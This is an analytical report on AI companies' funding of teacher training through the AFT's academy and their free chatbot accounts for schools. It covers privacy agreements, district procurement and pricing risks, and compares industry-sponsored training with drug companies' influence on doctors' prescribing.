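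Some experts also worried about the letter-writing agents. A teacher who gives an agent details about each family and lets it imitate her writing may remember less about the families and know their children less well, even though her letters to parents are more personal.

*Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?* (Shen, 2026) reported that teachers at a workshop in May saw promise in AI for planning lessons but worried that it would weaken students' thinking. The academy seems to have responded to such doubts. Its most popular class is about cognitive offloading, which means letting a machine do the thinking, according to *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning* (Weingarten, 2026). A company would not normally choose to advertise its chatbot with a course on when pupils shouldn't use one.

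### How many teachers the academy has trained

The union has publicized its target much more than its results. In a June 2026 article, Buyinza repeated the 400,000 target but didn't say how many teachers the academy had trained so far. The union's Share My Lesson page did the same in November.

To meet its five-year target at a steady pace, the academy would have to train 80,000 teachers a year. It planned to start teaching in autumn 2025, in temporary rooms, so by late 2026 it would have been teaching for about a year. A new organisation would probably start slowly and speed up, and 30,000 or 40,000 teachers in the first year would be a respectable result. But if the academy trained 30,000, it would have to average 92,500 a year over the other four.

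It isn't clear when the academy began teaching. A photo caption in Education Week could mean that the March 2026 session was the academy's first anywhere, or only its first at UFT headquarters. If it was the first anywhere, the San Antonio workshop was an ordinary AFT event and the academy started several months late.

About 100 teachers in total attended the workshops that journalists visited in San Antonio and New York, but online courses could have reached thousands more. The AFT could clear this up by publishing how many people finished a course, how long the course was, and how many earned a credential.

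### "We're the meal"

Some of Weingarten's members felt she had cozied up to Big Tech by making the deal, Singer told Fresh Air. A few teachers and professors warned publicly that chatbots could automate core parts of their work, such as marking. Lois Weiner, a retired education professor and retiree member of the UFT, told Singer, "We aren't sitting at the table. We're the meal." On the social network Bluesky, she accused the AFT of selling out.

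Weiner was reversing the union's own slogan. The academy's website tells members that "you're either at the table or on the menu", and Weingarten's main argument for the deal was that it would give teachers a seat at the table while the companies were still shaping their products. Both sides think AI could harm teachers, but they disagree about whether working with the companies makes this less likely.

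Weiner has a point about marking. The trainers in San Antonio showed teachers a machine doing this part of their job, and a union that teaches its members to hand over marking makes it easier for a district to ask later why it needs so many teachers. But districts can buy marking software whether or not the AFT runs workshops, and teachers who have used it can better explain to a school board what it gets wrong.

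When Singer raised the companies' conflict of interest, Weingarten didn't deny it. She said some of them were "in it for profit" and that they and the union had "two fundamentally different goals". But she argued that schools needed the training and had nobody else to pay for it, telling Gecker, "There is no one else who is helping us with this."

That is only partly true, because others were paying for training, though not for enough of it. Klein reported figures from the research organisation RAND showing that 48% of districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year earlier. RAND expected the share to reach nearly three-quarters by autumn 2025. But much of this training was evidently limited. In a survey that Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation released in May 2026, nearly 70% of teachers said they had received no guidance on using AI for one-on-one teaching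 or tutoring, and 47% had received none on using it to make assignments.

The AFT could also have paid for the academy itself, perhaps on a smaller scale and without the Manhattan premises. Spread over five years, $23 million is $4.6 million a year, or about $2.56 for each of the union's 1.8 million members. Dues have other uses, and many of the union's nurses would reasonably object to paying for a course on lesson planning.

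Weil took a softer line with doubters. He told Tech & Learning that teachers should be sceptical "because Big Tech in the past has abandoned teachers". He invited them to come and see whether the training suited their classrooms, and said that those who attended the AFT's AI sessions tended to leave less sceptical. That is encouraging if they had learned to use the tools safely, though a critic would reply that the companies are also paying to make teachers less sceptical.

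### "Devices down, eyes up, hands-on"

On 27 May 2026, less than a year after the launch, Weingarten was much more critical of technology in a speech at the National Press Club in Washington. "Intentional or not, all this tech has been a huge experiment on kids," she said, according to the published text, *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (Weingarten, 2026). She proposed a ten-point plan for schools that included three age-based limits. Children up to second grade (about 8 years old) would not use screens, even for tests, without a compelling reason such as a disability. Elementary schools would have no student-facing AI. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, would be off limits until at least age 16.

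Older pupils could still use AI in school, under a teacher's supervision. Weingarten also wanted a tax on large technology companies to pay for the disruption AI causes, and research on AI in schools that the industry doesn't fund.

In her column the next month, Weingarten traced her alarm to a conversation with Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* is about the harm that phones and social media do to young people. She called the conversation "my OMG moment". Singer's explanation was more political. She told Fresh Air that Weingarten was "a very savvy politician" who could see the public turning against AI, with protests over data centres and lawsuits from parents whose children had died by suicide after forming relationships with chatbots. The two explanations are compatible, because noticing what worries parents and members is part of a union president's job.

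Singer said Weingarten admitted in the speech that she had been wrong and had mistaken technology that keeps children hooked for technology that would help them learn. The passages on AI in the published text contain no such admission, so she may have added it when she spoke. The clearest change in the union's position was on young children. It had set no minimum age for pupils when it announced the academy, but now it wanted children kept away from AI until they had left elementary school.

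Weingarten kept the academy, and in the same speech defended it as a way "to help teachers master AI so that AI doesn't master them". She said she wasn't calling for a ban on AI or "a Chromebook bonfire". A week later she told education journalists that if the union didn't do something to help teachers with the technology, even something controversial, "then shame on us".

This is more consistent than it may sound, because the academy mostly teaches teachers to use AI in their own work. Under the ten-point plan, Aguirre could still use a chatbot to make vocabulary cards and print them for her first graders, but she couldn't show them an AI-generated storybook on a screen or let them talk to the chatbot themselves.

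The union's position on funding is harder to defend. Weingarten wants research on AI in schools to be free of industry money, presumably because money can influence results even when nobody intends it to, and the same worry applies to training. The plan comes close to conceding this, since according to Sparks it also calls on the federal government to develop teacher training that is independent of AI developers. The union's practical answer is that, of the two, only the academy exists so far.

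The speech does count against the harshest version of Weiner's charge. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had paid for the union's flagship AI project, and its president was now demanding that the government tax their industry and keep their products out of elementary schools. If the companies had hoped to buy her silence, they failed. They may have had the more modest aim of making chatbots a normal part of a teacher's week, and nothing in the speech hindered that.

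### The convention vote

On 18 July 2026, more than 3,000 AFT delegates meeting in Washington made the plan official policy. *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the resolution they adopted, commits the union to oppose student-facing AI in elementary schools and to support the tax, the screen ban and industry-free research. It also backs workers' right to refuse unsafe or untested AI systems that an employer adopts without consulting them.

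The same resolution commits the AFT to promote the academy as "a trusted, educator-led initiative". The resolution doesn't mention Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. A delegate who wanted limits on AI but disliked the companies' money had to vote for or against the whole resolution, unless the convention voted on its parts separately.

Delegates also re-elected Weingarten to a tenth two-year term, "overwhelmingly" according to AFT (2026). Her re-election doesn't show what delegates thought of the academy, because the convention also dealt with reading instruction, private school vouchers and the midterm elections. *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026) gives no vote count for the AI resolution, so Weiner's side may have been a handful of people or a sizeable minority.

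Weingarten told the convention that the union was still negotiating with the companies over privacy and other safeguards. These talks were the main test of whether the partnership gave the union influence over the companies. In May she had said that all three had agreed "in principle" to the union's standards but were slow to sign up fully because they would have to change their products. Microsoft agreed to a set of standards in September, and Anthropic signed a binding agreement on 9 November (AFT, 2026). The partnership gave the union people to negotiate with, which Weiner's criticism doesn't take into account. But both companies settled only after the AFT had begun campaigning to keep firms that refused its terms out of schools, so the threat of losing customers may have influenced them more than the partnership did.

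## Free accounts and training run by the companies

The academy teaches union members to use several companies' tools, but the companies also give teachers free accounts, and these have spread quickly. By August 2026, OpenAI was offering free access and training to more than 300,000 educators and staff at over 100 school organisations, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026). That is about three-quarters of the academy's five-year target, but the comparison overstates OpenAI's reach a little, because the company's figure seems to count everyone at those organisations who can have an account, including people who never open it.

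OpenAI added 55 school systems that month. One was Northside in San Antonio, whose teachers had tried ChatGPT and four other tools at the union's workshop the previous September, though the workshop may have had nothing to do with the deal. Garcia (2026) reported in *Northside ISD joins list of school districts partnering with OpenAI* that the district said ChatGPT for Teachers could save time.

### What each company gives away

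| Offer | Who qualifies | What is free | Free until | Afterwards | May inputs train models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teachers | Staff of accredited US K-12 schools and districts | ChatGPT with OpenAI's flagship model and administrator controls | June 2028 | OpenAI may charge, but aims to keep it affordable | Not by default |
| Claude for Teachers | US K-12 school and district staff aged 18 or over | Features of the paid Pro plan, teaching tools and links to curricula | 30 July 2028 | No price given; Anthropic hopes to keep it free | No |
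| Gemini in Google's school software | Staff and pupils at schools that use the software | Gemini alongside the school apps | No end date given | Not given | No |
| Microsoft Elevate for Educators and related software | Educators and schools; some software is for college students | Courses, credentials and premium software | Membership runs year-round; no period given for the software | Not given | No, for districts that adopt terms on offer since 1 November 2026, with an exception for safety data |

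OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their teacher accounts to other school staff. Anyone who works for an accredited American school or district can use ChatGPT for Teachers, and one Illinois district trained everybody from librarians to maintenance staff and switchboard operators to use it. Claude for Teachers also covers classroom aides, librarians and administrators, but only in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Teachers*. Pupils cannot use either product. Google does let pupils use Gemini, although it has said it will turn it off by default for them.

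Claude for Teachers has more features made for schools. It connects to a database of academic standards for all 50 states, which also lists the smaller skills beneath each standard and the order in which pupils usually learn them. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude for Teachers*, gives the example of a teacher who has Claude review the day's exit tickets (short checks at the end of a lesson) at 4pm every school day and adjust the next day's plan. Dylan Kane, who teaches middle school maths in Leadville, Colorado, told Education Week he wasn't sure how much a connection to state standards matters to teachers.

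Microsoft's January 2026 offer, Elevate for Educators, is mainly training. Members get self-paced courses, live sessions, AI-powered simulations and credentials, and districts can earn recognition for supporting their teachers' development, Langreo reported.

Both companies have already extended their free periods. OpenAI first promised free access through June 2027 and later added a year. Anthropic offered one year in its launch announcement to anyone who signed up by 30 June 2027, but now promises on its *Claude for Teachers* support page that use will be free through 30 July 2028, no matter how early a teacher joined. Unless the companies extend their offers again, 2028-29 will be the first school year in which a district might have to pay for either product.

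OpenAI and Anthropic are vague about what happens when their free periods end. OpenAI "may introduce or adjust pricing" and promises advance notice, according to its help page *ChatGPT for Teachers*. Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, told Education Week that the company hopes to keep its product free after the first year and that his team has no revenue goals. That may well be true of his team, but the rest of Anthropic needs revenue, and districts can't rely on a hope when they budget. Gemini has no comparable deadline because schools get it with apps they already use.

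### Whether the companies train on what teachers type

Anthropic makes the simplest promise of the four, that it will not use teachers' inputs or Claude's answers to train its models. OpenAI makes the same promise "by default", which suggests that somebody could change the setting. Its contract with individual teachers, *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), is stricter and rules out any use of their content to develop or improve its services.

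Teachers also accept a student data agreement, which overrides the teacher's contract where the two conflict. In it, OpenAI (2025) agrees that information about pupils belongs to the school and promises not to sell it or use it for advertising aimed at pupils. But the agreement lets OpenAI use de-identified data, from which someone has removed anything that points to a particular pupil, for any purpose that privacy law allows. A lawyer for a cautious district would want OpenAI to confirm in writing that those purposes don't include training.

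De-identified data is also not always anonymous. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, reported that current AI models can often identify people by combining background facts and writing style, though researchers haven't tested this on school data.

The same student data agreement allows OpenAI to use student data to recommend products to teachers. A company could use the data to help a teacher, for example by suggesting a reading tool when pupils are struggling with reading, but it could also use the data to sell an upgrade.

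How Microsoft can use school data depends on the terms of a district's agreement. Under the standard it agreed with the union in September, the company can't train models on data from students or educators, apart from some safety-related data. It may still fix bugs and improve products using de-identified records of how people use its tools. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* describes these protections as something districts can add to their agreements, so a district that wants them should ask for them.

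### From a teacher's sign-up to a district account

A teacher can sign up for ChatGPT for Teachers with a school email address. An outside company, SheerID, confirms that the teacher works at a school, and the teacher then ticks a box to accept OpenAI's terms.

A teacher who ticks the box declares that she has all the authorisation she needs from her school and accepts the terms on its behalf. Many teachers presumably tick it without asking anyone. The principal may not have heard of the product, and the district may have its own rules about who can sign contracts.

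A teacher in the programme can now upload her lesson plans, save projects and invite colleagues from the same district to a shared workspace, which she manages by default. It is hard to tell how much teachers use these accounts. According to an analysis by OpenAI, educators sent ChatGPT more than 1.9 million messages about report cards, lesson planning, substitute plans and teacher evaluations between 1 January and 16 July 2026. If they all came from the nearly 150,000 teachers and staff in the programme's first group, that is about 13 messages each in 28 weeks, or roughly one a fortnight. Some teachers probably use it every day and many others hardly at all. The count also excludes messages on other topics.

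The district can then take over the accounts. An administrator can "claim" the district's email domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. This lets OpenAI direct staff with matching addresses to a workspace that the district runs, and workspaces that teachers set up themselves can become inaccessible. The district's administrators may be able to read what teachers have written there. OpenAI warns teachers about this in its terms and tells them to use the account only for school work.

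Anthropic's process is similar but has a firmer deadline. Its *Set up Claude for Teachers for your school or district* requires an administrator to prove that he works for the district, accept the terms for everyone and verify the email domain. The district starts with up to 500 places and can ask for more. Everyone who already has a Claude account on the domain then gets 30 days to move what they can or start afresh. If a teacher does nothing, perhaps because she missed an email, Anthropic deletes her account and data at the deadline, including any lessons she had built in Claude.

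Bringing teachers' individual accounts under district management lets the district control who has access, apply one set of privacy terms and stop staff from using consumer accounts for school business. It also turns those users into a single organisation with an administrator, a signed agreement and a record of how much each school uses the product, all of which a salesperson would want before proposing a price.

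A district could start paying Anthropic before 2028. Free accounts have usage limits, and Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026) explains that charges for exceeding those limits are off by default but can be turned on by an administrator. An administrator might well do so if teachers keep reaching the limit during report card season.

### The August clarification about student work

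The district's agreement matters most when teachers upload pupils' work. At the July launch, Bent said Claude could use a pupil's past test results and assignments to write lesson plans for that pupil while the teacher slept, according to Chalkbeat's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers* (2026). This use is attractive, but a teacher who signed up on her own may not have the legal right to try it.

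Anthropic corrected itself twice. On 21 July it added a note to the launch announcement that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data in Claude. On 28 August it replaced its examples of analysing student data with ones that use de-identified data, and explained that teachers need authorisation from their school or district to use information that identifies pupils. According to Sparks, teachers who uploaded student work might break FERPA without additional approval from their district.

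FERPA's exception for software companies requires the school to keep control of the records, which it doesn't have when a teacher signs up alone. Even without a name, an essay about a pupil's family can identify the pupil who wrote it.

Anthropic currently advises teachers to keep identifiable student information out of an individual account unless the district has authorised the teacher to decide. TCEA's *Claude for Teachers is free for a year but I have questions*, a post by a Texas educators' association, suggests using made-up names, blank templates or properly de-identified examples. It also tells teachers to check with their district before signing up, and accepts that a district may want to block Claude while it reviews the product.

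This advice is sensible, but it reduces the time the tool saves. To ask Claude what her students had misunderstood, a high school teacher with 150 essays would first have to remove the names and read each essay for other clues to who wrote it, which would give her most of the answer.

Anthropic launched the district version of Claude on the same day as the second correction. The company could hardly have told teachers they needed their district's approval without giving districts a way to grant it, but teachers who want to use Claude for its most useful purpose now have a reason to ask their districts to sign up.

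In November, Anthropic also accepted the union's privacy standard, which requires it to use student and educator information only for authorised educational purposes. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reported that the terms apply to the company's existing agreements with districts. A teacher with an individual account has no such agreement, so she should probably still follow TCEA's advice.

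### One privacy agreement for 16 states

American school districts normally want a software company to sign a data privacy agreement before it handles student information. Negotiating each agreement takes time and legal help, and districts need many agreements. Jeff Wallis, technology director of the Mount Mansfield district in Vermont, told state legislators that his schools use more than 110 software tools. His district pays a nonprofit cooperative $1 per pupil per year to draft, negotiate and monitor the agreements.

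The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a nonprofit collaboration that includes schools and districts, exists so that districts don't have to repeat this work. Wallis (2026) explained the process in *Testimony to the Vermont House Commerce Committee*. One district signs a model agreement with a company. If the company will offer the same terms to others, it signs an attachment called Exhibit E, which any other district covered by the offer can sign to get the same protections. The agreement then goes into a shared database. Districts have signed or joined more than 275,000 agreements in this way since 2016.

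OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its offers under this system covered 16 states, including Texas, New York, Illinois and Ohio. A separate agreement covers California. The Ohio teacher's district in the example above could therefore accept terms that OpenAI has already signed, and the district's lawyers would only need to read them.

OpenAI called the 16-state agreement "a first for the industry". It may be the first of that size from an AI company, but forms covering several states were already in use. Wallis attached to his testimony a 2023 agreement between his district and the design software company Corel, on a form written for five New England states.

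A4L Community's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, the consortium's shared form, covers privacy but leaves the district and the company to settle the price, the length of the contract and the schedule of services. Accepting OpenAI's privacy terms in 2026 therefore does not protect a district against a high price in 2028.

If a company later wants to change the attachment that lists the student data it handles, it must notify every district that has joined. A district then has 30 days to object in writing, or the change becomes part of its agreement. A district with 110 tools and a small technology office could easily miss one of these notices. Keeping track of them is presumably part of what Wallis's district pays $1 per pupil for.

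### The first paid year: an illustration

OpenAI hasn't set a price for schools after June 2028, so any estimate has to use a price from elsewhere. Starbridge, a company that tracks public-sector purchasing for vendors, lists an order form in which the University of Maryland bought ChatGPT Enterprise for 1,000 users at $30 each per month, or $360,000 for the year from July 2025.

At that price, a district that bought accounts for all of its 5,000 teachers would owe:

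5,000 teachers × $30 × 12 months = $1,800,000

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Enterprise is a different product, the price comes from a university, and OpenAI says it wants to keep the teachers' version affordable. A district also wouldn't need to buy accounts for teachers who don't use them. If 2,000 of the 5,000 teachers used their accounts regularly and OpenAI charged $10 a month for each, the district would pay $240,000 a year.

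At 15 pupils per teacher, the district would have 75,000 pupils, and $1.8 million would be $24 per pupil. That is about twice the roughly $12 Singer quoted for the service that tracks and locks down a child's laptop. A district could afford it, but it would have to cut something else or find new money, and the school board would notice the expense.

Districts could also learn of a new price too late to budget for it. Under its terms with teachers, OpenAI can charge for services that used to be free, and must give at least 30 days' notice of an increase in subscription prices. Districts usually plan a year's budget much further ahead than that. A district that depends on the product should ask for a price by the winter before the free period ends, while it still has time to try something else.

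The district would have some bargaining power. A purchase of $1.8 million would almost certainly require competitive bidding, and Anthropic could then offer a lower price. Google would be an even stronger competitor, since many of the same districts already get Gemini at no extra charge. The companies also promise to make one part of leaving fairly easy. Anthropic, for example, will return a departing district's data on request and delete its own copies within 30 days, except where the law requires it to keep them. Retraining several thousand people to use another chatbot would take longer.

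This competition may be why the free periods keep getting longer. If one company starts charging while the others don't, it could lose most of the users it spent years attracting. OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore keep their basic versions free indefinitely and charge only for higher usage limits, accounts for pupils or extra controls for administrators.

### Courses, workshops and Teach For All

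The companies also train teachers directly, outside the union's academy. In summer 2026 more than 1,600 teachers, administrators and district leaders took part in OpenAI's "AI Skills Jams", run with the Walton Family Foundation, where company mentors helped them with tasks from their own jobs. A music teacher in Fairfax used ChatGPT to make a planning guide for the whole year from her curriculum, grading policies and district rules. OpenAI reports that participants responded favourably. But they make up only about 0.5% of the 300,000 people OpenAI counts in its partner districts, so most of the others will have to learn from their districts, from colleagues or online.

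Anthropic wrote one of its courses, *AI Fluency for PK-12 Teachers*, with Teach For America, which recruits teachers for schools in poor areas. It and the American Federation of Teachers also made a module for training other trainers. Both are licensed for reuse by others, and Anthropic says neither is specific to Claude, so a district that has chosen Gemini could teach the course. In Detroit, Anthropic is to train teachers at a few schools to use Claude for Teachers and study the effects on the teachers' wellbeing and practice.

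There is demand for this training. Langreo cited surveys by the EdWeek Research Center in which half of teachers had attended at least one session on AI by autumn 2025, up from 29% in early 2024. Kane, the Colorado maths teacher, said teaching can be isolating, so he could see why teachers would join the companies' online communities. But he didn't think he needed the training himself. He teaches mostly without technology, and said more of it wouldn't help pupils who are behind and unmotivated.

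Anthropic's largest training programme is its partnership with Teach For All in 63 countries. The headline figure of 100,000 educators is a little misleading, because eWEEK's *Anthropic Roll Outs Global AI Training Program for Teachers* (2026) describes it as the number of "teachers and alumni" the company expects to reach, and some alumni have presumably left teaching. The accompanying figure of 1.5 million students covers everyone the network serves, including children whose teachers may never take a course.

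More unusually, the deal promises teachers a role as "co-architects", and they are also to build tools for their own classrooms, according to Axios. Teachers in Nairobi or Lima could plausibly improve Claude by telling Anthropic about problems that its staff in San Francisco might not think of, such as how Claude handles a local curriculum or a slow internet connection.

It is difficult to check whether this has happened. Anthropic says it built the tools in Claude for Teachers, its American product, around the tasks that teachers said mattered most, and revised them after early feedback from classrooms, including some at Prospect Schools in Brooklyn. It hasn't credited any comparable change to Teach For All's teachers in other countries, who can't get Claude for Teachers and depend on whatever access the partnership gives them. Anthropic could make the claim more convincing by publishing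 a list of what teachers asked for and what it changed.

OpenAI describes the relationship similarly, saying its district partners "help us build". Its terms with individual teachers allow it to use their feedback without restriction or payment, although a "co-architect" would normally expect a fee. Such clauses are common in software contracts, and most teachers probably don't mind.

### How a district vets a chatbot

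A teacher can sign up for a free account without anyone else approving the product. Wallis said that in his Vermont district, a teacher who asks for new software fills in a form about what she wants pupils to learn and what the tool offers that others don't. Staff then check whether the company will sign a privacy agreement, whether the software fits the curriculum, and what it would cost, including support and training. If it passes, a small group of teachers and pupils tries it before the district makes it available more widely. OpenAI's 16-state agreement speeds up only the privacy check. Wallis acknowledged that not every district in Vermont is this careful.

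Miami-Dade did something similar on a much larger scale before it gave Gemini to more than 100,000 high school students. Singer told Fresh Air that the district was "very careful" in vetting chatbots and choosing a brand. It then gave teachers what she called rigorous training on privacy, safety and other matters. It seemed to her that officials tried to control everything they could.

The training seems to have shown in the English class she visited, where the teacher had Gemini check each essay's structure and evidence but not its style or word choice. If a pupil had given one piece of evidence and needed three, Gemini pointed this out, and the pupil could fix it before handing the essay in. The teacher planned to read Gemini's comments alongside the essays to judge whether the comments had helped.

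This arrangement doesn't save the teacher much time, since she has to check the chatbot's comments as well as the essays. The pupils benefit because they get a response within the lesson, when they might otherwise wait days. The arrangement also depends on a teacher who knows what to ask Gemini for and is willing to check the results, and it would be hard to train every high school teacher in such a large district to that level.

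Singer visited early, when teachers were still experimenting, and the product has changed since. A district can test a chatbot thoroughly before it signs up, but the company can add features afterwards, as Google did when it opened Gemini in Classroom to younger pupils in August 2026. Miami-Dade would have to keep vetting Gemini for as long as its pupils use it.

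## Whether company-funded training is marketing

Miami-Dade chose its own chatbot and then trained more than 1,000 teachers to use it, according to PBS's *Schools Race to Keep Pace with AI in the Classroom* (2026). In many other districts, the company that makes the chatbot pays for or runs the training. Critics say this makes the training a form of marketing.

Critics argue that company-funded training works as marketing. In their account, a company pays for a workshop on its own chatbot, and teachers get used to the chatbot and recommend it to colleagues. When the free period ends, the district pays for the tool its staff already know. The trainers can promote the product without saying anything false, just by leaving out questions that could hurt sales, such as whether pupils would learn more without a chatbot.

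Natasha Singer makes the fullest case in her September 2026 book, *Coding Kids*. After interviewing more than 100 people in education and technology, she concluded that a few large companies had influenced nearly every stage of what schools teach and how they teach it. According to The Next Web, *How Big Tech Captured American Schools* (Singer, 2026), a newspaper excerpt from the book, compares computing with other subjects. Apple offers high schools a free Advanced Placement (college-level) course that teaches Swift, its own language for writing iPhone apps, and Microsoft offers a rival course built on Minecraft. Raytheon, the missile maker, offers no such course in physics, and Pfizer offers none in biology.

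Singer also writes that many parents would object if Exxon Mobil wrote their children's environmental science curriculum. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, replied that this is "exactly what happens" in environmental education, in medicine and almost everywhere else. He is probably right that technology companies aren't unique, but that is hardly a reason to stop worrying about them, and it may be a reason to examine oil companies' lessons more closely.

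Singer's other complaint is about what the courses leave out. She told Fresh Air that when she asks companies what they mean by AI literacy, they sometimes say it means learning to use their own chatbot. A course based on that definition could teach the chatbot very well, but it probably wouldn't cover the alternatives. Singer wants pupils to learn who built these systems, who profits from them and what biases they have. She also objects that Microsoft and Google urge teachers to prepare children for an "AI-driven" or "AI-first" future without asking whether the children want one.

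Company money can also affect which subjects get attention. Singer's example is data science, which teaches pupils to judge statistics in the news or in scientific papers. She thinks schools neglected it during the enthusiasm for coding partly because no trillion-dollar company was pushing for it. When she put this to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, he agreed that schools needed all the new subjects.

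Some direct evidence points to a commercial motive. In January 2026 NBC News reported on internal Google documents, including a November 2020 slide about children who get used to the company's products at school. The slide read, "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life" (quoted in Greenhalgh, 2026, *Google's work in schools aims to create a 'pipeline of future users'*). An interviewee in Education Week's *What Does Big Tech Want From Schools?* (2020) said the goal was not to keep people from knowing other tools, "but really preferring ours". Both remarks predate today's chatbots, and neither is about a particular course for teachers, but they strongly suggest that at least some people in the industry see schools as a source of customers.

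It is less clear how well the strategy works. Singer told Fresh Air that companies mainly gained goodwill from promoting coding lessons, and that she didn't know how much it had helped them with hiring. Goodwill is valuable, but it does not guarantee that a company will win contracts.

### What sponsored meals and courses do to doctors

"Industry funds what helps industry," Adriane Fugh-Berman told Singer. Fugh-Berman is a pharmacology professor at Georgetown University who studies how drug companies influence medicine. Drug companies have paid for doctors' meals, conferences and courses for decades. Researchers can measure the results because American authorities publish both the payments and the prescriptions that doctors write under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people.

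The largest study of meals is by DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*. They compared prescriptions by 279,669 doctors for four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. The average meal cost less than $20. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to choose it over its alternatives, with odds ratios from 1.18 for a cholesterol drug to 2.18 for an antidepressant. (An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.)

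The antidepressant made up only 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, so an odds ratio of 2.18 means an increase to about 1.3%. The cholesterol drug's share would rise from 8.8% to about 10.2%. One cheap lunch is therefore associated with a noticeable change in prescribing, though most doctors still choose another drug most of the time.

Company-funded training may affect doctors' prescribing more than free meals do. *Association of Industry Payments to Physicians With the Prescribing of Brand-name Statins* (Yeh, Franklin and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,444 Massachusetts doctors who prescribed statins, which lower cholesterol. Payments for training were associated with a 4.8% higher rate of prescribing brand-name statins over cheaper generic ones. Other kinds of payment, including meals, had no such association. This conflicts with DeJong's result on meals, perhaps because Yeh's team looked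 at all brand-name statins while DeJong's looked at the specific drug that each meal promoted.

The closest parallel to a teachers' workshop is a course for doctors funded by a drug company. For *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding* (1988), Bowman and Pearle surveyed doctors just before and six months after three such courses, each paid for mostly by one company. Overall, the doctors' prescribing shifted in favour of the sponsors' drugs. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) reports that in one course, new prescriptions for the sponsor's drug rose from 31.4% to 50.1%.

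That is a big change, but the study is weak. The doctors reported their own prescribing, many didn't return the forms, and the study didn't account for other influences on them. Carlat (2008) noted in *Using CME to build market share* that the study also predates the current rules on company funding of doctors' courses, and that only three studies had measured how such courses affect prescribing.

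The problem with nearly all this research is that drug companies choose whom to invite. If they invite doctors who already like the drug, those doctors will prescribe more of it whether or not they get lunch. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* (Wood, Podrasky and colleagues, including Fugh-Berman, 2017) accepts this possibility but considers it more likely that gifts change prescribing, and calls for a ban on them.

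A later estimate is smaller. Colleen Carey of Cornell University and two colleagues found an average monthly increase of 4% in sales of the promoted drugs over the year after a marketing visit, Medical Xpress (2020) reported. That is still a good return for the company. The team also examined the industry's claim that the visits educate doctors, and found no evidence that doctors went on to prescribe better drugs.

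Brax and colleagues reviewed 19 studies, 15 of which found a consistent link between company contact and more, worse or costlier prescribing. They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate. Sponsored education seems likely to move doctors somewhat towards the sponsor's product, but the effect seems unlikely to be as large as in the 1988 study.

Doctors mostly don't notice when drug companies influence them. In one American survey of trainee doctors, 61% believed that company gifts and contacts didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed the same of other doctors (Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach, 2017, *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*). Similarly, a teacher who is sure that the marketing in a company workshop didn't influence her may be right, but her confidence isn't good evidence.

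### How far teachers are like doctors

Doctors and teachers both influence purchases that other people pay for. A doctor chooses the drug, and the patient and the insurer pay for it. Teachers and principals have a lot of influence over what a district buys, but the money comes from the district's budget. A seller can therefore gain sales by persuading people who don't pay for the product.

A doctor can prescribe a brand-name statin without asking anyone, but a teacher who likes Copilot can't commit her district to buying it. The district may run a competition, test rival products or ban them all. PBS reported that Miami-Dade's staff spent months trying to provoke bad answers from several companies' chatbots before choosing Gemini. A favourable impression from a workshop would probably count for less in Miami-Dade than in a small district with no one to do the testing.

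Harm is also harder to define in schools. A brand-name statin often has a cheap generic alternative, so an unnecessary brand-name prescription is a measurable waste of money. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent to generics. If a workshop makes a teacher prefer Copilot to Gemini, her pupils may lose little or nothing. They could lose more if it persuades her to use a chatbot for work they would learn more from doing themselves, but spending records would not show that loss.

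Schools have weaker protection than medicine in other ways. A drug company has to show regulators that its product works before selling it, while an AI company needs no such approval to put a chatbot in a classroom. Wood and colleagues explained that drug companies must also report payments to doctors of as little as $10, and the government publishes the reports. There is no national register where parents can look up which companies have trained their children's teachers. Medicine's rules have gaps too, since no national law stops doctors from accepting drug companies' gifts.

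The lack of records makes the central question about teachers very hard to answer. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) notes that there is little evidence of what educators do with AI after training. To repeat DeJong's study in schools, a researcher would need to know which teachers attended which company's workshop and which chatbot each teacher used afterwards. The companies and districts could supply much of this information if they wanted to.

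### The companies' defence

Brad Smith told Singer that companies had stepped in where the public sector "has failed to do what it's supposed to do". In his view, public schools weren't equipped to introduce modern subjects such as computer science fast enough. He thought it would be better if schools could do this themselves, but that help from companies was better than nothing, and he asked her to think where computer science would be without it.

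His colleague Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft Elevate, told Langreo that an AI provider has "a responsibility" to help make AI literacy a universal basic skill. The claim that schools lacked the money has independent support. In Education Week (2018), Jan Cuny of the National Science Foundation credited the technology industry with "a big service" because schools couldn't pay for computer science through their normal funding.

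Google's version of the argument is about fairness. Maggie Johnson, who runs the company's charitable arm, says it has supplied free coding materials to millions of underserved students. Google's website for schools also describes grants to nonprofits and efforts to train more girls and under-represented students in computational thinking. The argument is strong because a rich suburb can hire a computer science teacher or an independent trainer, while a poor rural district may have no lessons without Google's and would lose the most if the companies withdrew.

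Many teachers also want the training. Langreo reported that districts have other urgent problems, such as low achievement and poor mental health among pupils, and often lack expertise in AI. Only 18% of public school teachers said their administrators had given them formal guidance on AI tools, according to Gallup figures cited by The Next Web. A teacher whose pupils already use ChatGPT at home can reasonably choose not to wait for her district to offer training.

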